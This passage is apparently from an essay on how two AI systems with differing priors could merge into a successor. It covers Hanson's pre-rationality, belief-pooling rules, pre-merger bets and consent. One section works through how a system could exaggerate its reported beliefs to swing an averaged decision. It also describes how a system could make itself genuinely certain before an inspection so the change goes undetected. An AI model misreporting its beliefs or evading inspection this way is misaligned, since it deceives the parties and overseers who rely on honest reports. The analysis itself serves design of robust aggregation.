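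Suppose Alpha and Beta have exchanged everything they know, and Alpha still gives a new drug a 0.8 chance of working while Beta gives it 0.2. They can test whether missing evidence explains the gap. In the essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines one agent telling another, "I expect your future estimate to be lower than mine." If they are Bayesians with a common prior, the second agent will take the warning into account, and the first can no longer expect a difference in that direction. Hanson notes that people often still expect one. If Alpha and Beta do too, either their priors differ or at least one of them isn't an ideal Bayesian.

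Some people think that differing priors are beyond criticism. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that they need a justification, because every prior comes from somewhere and an agent can have beliefs about where. He represents these beliefs by a *pre-prior*, which is what the agent would believe before learning which priors it and the others were going to get. His condition, *pre-rationality*, is that for every event E,

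(Alpha's pre-prior for E, given everyone's actual priors) = (Alpha's prior for E)

The same must hold for any other priors the agents might have received. Suppose a random number, drawn when the systems were built, decided which of them got a prior of 0.8 and which got 0.2. The draw had nothing to do with the drug, so Alpha's pre-prior should give the drug the same chance of working whichever way the draw went. But pre-rationality requires that chance to be 0.8 if Alpha drew the optimistic prior and 0.2 if it drew the pessimistic one. So a pre-rational Alpha can't keep its prior and also believe that the prior came from a random draw.

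To keep disagreeing, Alpha would have to believe that its own prior had special origins that make it tend to be high when the drug works. It would also have to believe that once its own prior is known, Beta's prior gives no further information about the drug. Beta would have to believe the same things in reverse. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whatever the size of the universe, even though ordinary genetic inheritance treats them both alike.

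This argument seems stronger for AI systems than for people, because developers can keep records of how they built each system. If Alpha's prior differs from Beta's because Alpha learned from other data, the difference is one of evidence, and they can share the data. If the difference comes from a random seed, neither system has a reason to defend its own prior. If Alpha's developer tried several designs and kept the one that forecast best, Alpha has some reason to trust its prior, but Beta can look at the test results and should also count them in favor of Alpha's prior.

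Hanson's condition doesn't determine what a system should believe instead. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* reports an objection from Dai about a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will expect coins to land heads two thirds or one third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about all other coins, which is absurd. The robot knows its prior is arbitrary, but keeping it breaks no law of probability, and the condition provides no way to find a better one.

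According to the essay, Hanson is right that something is wrong with the robot, and Dai is right that nobody has explained how to repair it. The closest thing to a model of such a repair is a robot that finds evidence that a cosmic ray has altered its memory and corrects its beliefs accordingly. The essay also says it is reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they differ only by genetic chance, but not to average their values. Hanson replies that a complete procedure for becoming rational is too much to ask for all at once. That is a fair reply from a theorist, but Alpha and Beta need some procedure before they can build their successor.

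One could also deny that the priors differ. We can rescale Alpha's utilities and describe it as sharing Beta's prior but caring four times as much about what happens if the drug works and a quarter as much if it doesn't. Hanson rejects this because calling an event unlikely doesn't mean the same as calling it unimportant. Rescaling would also leave the successor with the problem of state-dependent utilities.

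Critch's answer to this line of argument is that no physical agent is an ideal Bayesian, because ideal updating would take infinite computation. People and computers change their beliefs just by thinking, without observing anything new. He describes revising a prior in this way as changing "which Bayesian agent you are", and he considers his framework's failure to model this a major shortcoming.

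Suppose Alpha and Beta disagree about the result of a long simulation that neither has run. Both have the program and its inputs, so they have no evidence to share, and an ideal Bayesian would already know the answer. They should run the simulation, or as much of it as their computing resources allow. Critch's point therefore weakens the charge that lasting disagreement is irrational, but it also gives the systems another way to reduce disagreement. It also makes the successor harder to specify, because an agreement that fixes the successor's prior and requires it to update on what it observes doesn't cover what it should do when it thinks of something new.

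### Comparing the candidates

If some disagreement remains, the systems still have to choose. The table assumes that they want different things and, except in the first row, that their beliefs still differ.

| Successor's beliefs | Keeps ex ante unanimity | Has one prior | Stable under updating | Resists misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled evidence and a shared prior | Yes, once they have shared it | Yes | Yes | Partly |
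| Linear average | No | Yes | Only if formed once and then updated | No |
| Geometric average | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set of beliefs | Only if the parties' own sets overlap | No | Yes, if it updates every belief | No |
| Each party's own | Yes | No | Yes, with shifting weights | No |
| Independent judgement | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Only pooled evidence passes both of the first two tests, because sharing evidence has given the systems the same beliefs. By Mongin's theorem, no other row could pass both unless the successor ignored one of the systems. Even pooled evidence preserves only the agreements that remain after sharing. Ann and Bob, for example, would not both have refused to drill if they had shared their evidence first.

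A successor that forms its own judgement and treats the systems' reports only as evidence could discount reports from a system with a motive to exaggerate. But somebody has to choose its prior and its estimate of how reliable each system is. If Alpha and Beta can't agree about the drug, they may not be able to agree on a prior that largely determines what the successor will believe about it.

The last test matters because the systems will know the rule before they report their beliefs. Suppose the successor takes a linear average with equal weights. Honest reports of 0.8 and 0.2 give it a probability of 0.5. If Alpha reports certainty instead, the average rises to

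(1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6

If the successor will fund the drug only at a probability above 0.55, Alpha's lie gets the drug funded. Beta can respond by reporting zero, which brings the average back to 0.5. But if both systems always exaggerate, the successor's probability will be 0.5 whenever they lean in opposite directions, however strongly each leans. If Beta's real probability had been 0.4, for example, honest reports would have averaged 0.6, enough to fund the drug, but the exaggerated reports would still average 0.5.

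Geometric averaging is much more exposed. Honest reports again give 0.5, but the average moves further as Alpha exaggerates:

| Alpha's report (Beta reports 0.2) | Linear average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.595 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.5995 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

A successor that judges each system's utility by that system's own beliefs makes exaggeration riskier, because it shifts weight towards whichever system predicted better. With equal starting weights and honest reports, Alpha will have four times Beta's weight if the drug works and a quarter of it if the drug fails. If Alpha claimed certainty, it would have five times Beta's weight if the drug worked but none if it failed. Under Alpha's real belief, its expected share of the weight would fall slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. Honesty still isn't always the best policy, since Ann could gain cake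 by understating her confidence.

If inspection could reveal a system's real beliefs, it would discourage lies about them. But a system that expected an inspection could make itself really certain beforehand. It would then make worse decisions until the merger, though the loss would be small if the merger were soon. An inspector would need the system's earlier versions, or records of its past forecasts, to detect the change.

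### Betting before the merger

The systems could avoid some of this by settling their disagreements before merging. With the safe, each could try its combination, and they could merge the next day. In Dai's example, they must decide about the merger before trying the safe, but real systems could often wait.

A bet can also remove the disagreement that matters to the successor. Suppose Alpha and Beta each own one unit of computing capacity, and each system's utility is the logarithm of the capacity it holds, so extra capacity matters less the more it has. If they can bet on the drug at even odds, each does best by staking 0.6:

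| | Drug works | Drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha's capacity | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Beta's capacity | 0.4 | 1.6 |

After this bet, a little extra capacity if the drug works is worth 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 per unit to Alpha, and a little extra if it fails is worth 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The figures for Beta are the same. Both systems still disagree about the drug, but they now value small further gambles as a successor would if it assigned a probability of 0.5 to the drug working.

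However, the successor may undo the bet. If it takes over all the capacity and maximises the plain sum of the two utilities, it will devote one unit to each system's goals whether or not the drug works. To honour the bet, it has to weight Alpha's utility four times as heavily as Beta's if the drug works, and the reverse if it fails. Critch's theorem gives exactly these weights. If the result arrives before the merger, the successor does not need this rule, because the winner brings more capacity to the negotiation. If the bet is on something decades away, the successor would have to take on the obligation to honour it.

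Alpha and Beta could write a short list of such debts, with a limit on each, and let the successor use a single prior for everything else. No single prior would fit all of its behavior, but both systems would know the exceptions in advance. This seems safer than having a successor that settles a bet with every observation, including bets neither system knew it had made.

They might also decide not to bet. Cowen and Hanson suspect that ordinary disagreements come partly from each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. A system that recognised such a belief in itself would be less willing to bet.

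### Whether the systems would consent

In the case of the safe, each system expects to lose 0.7, the difference between 2.7 and 2, if the successor leaves the lock alone. Dai is right that they would therefore refuse to merge if merging brought no other benefit, but his first message listed several. If merging saved each system more than 0.7 by reducing bargaining, enforcement and missed deals, both would accept a successor that overrode them about the safe.

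Consent therefore depends on how far apart their beliefs are. The limit is the same as for Ann and Bob, twice the gap between their probabilities. One choice could leave Alpha and Beta worse off by up to 1.2 in total if their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but by only 0.04 if they are 0.51 and 0.49. Sharing evidence before merging usually improves the successor's judgement, and it can also make the merger easier to accept.

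The losses can add up over many decisions, and the systems can't correct them later. Ann and Bob could keep the right to give their manager an order whenever they agreed, but two systems that have shut down can't do this, so they would have to write any such limits into the successor. A more cautious plan would be for the systems to keep running, give the successor a small share of their assets, and see how often it overrides them.

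If both systems understand how the successor will form its beliefs and still agree to build it, they have unanimously chosen an agent that will sometimes go against their unanimous preferences. This is consistent, because they can prefer to build the successor while disliking some of the consequences. But their consent can itself be spurious, because it can rest on conflicting expectations. If the successor starts with an equal linear average of their beliefs and then updates it, each system expects to have, on average, 68 per cent of the influence over the successor's forecasts once the drug result is known.
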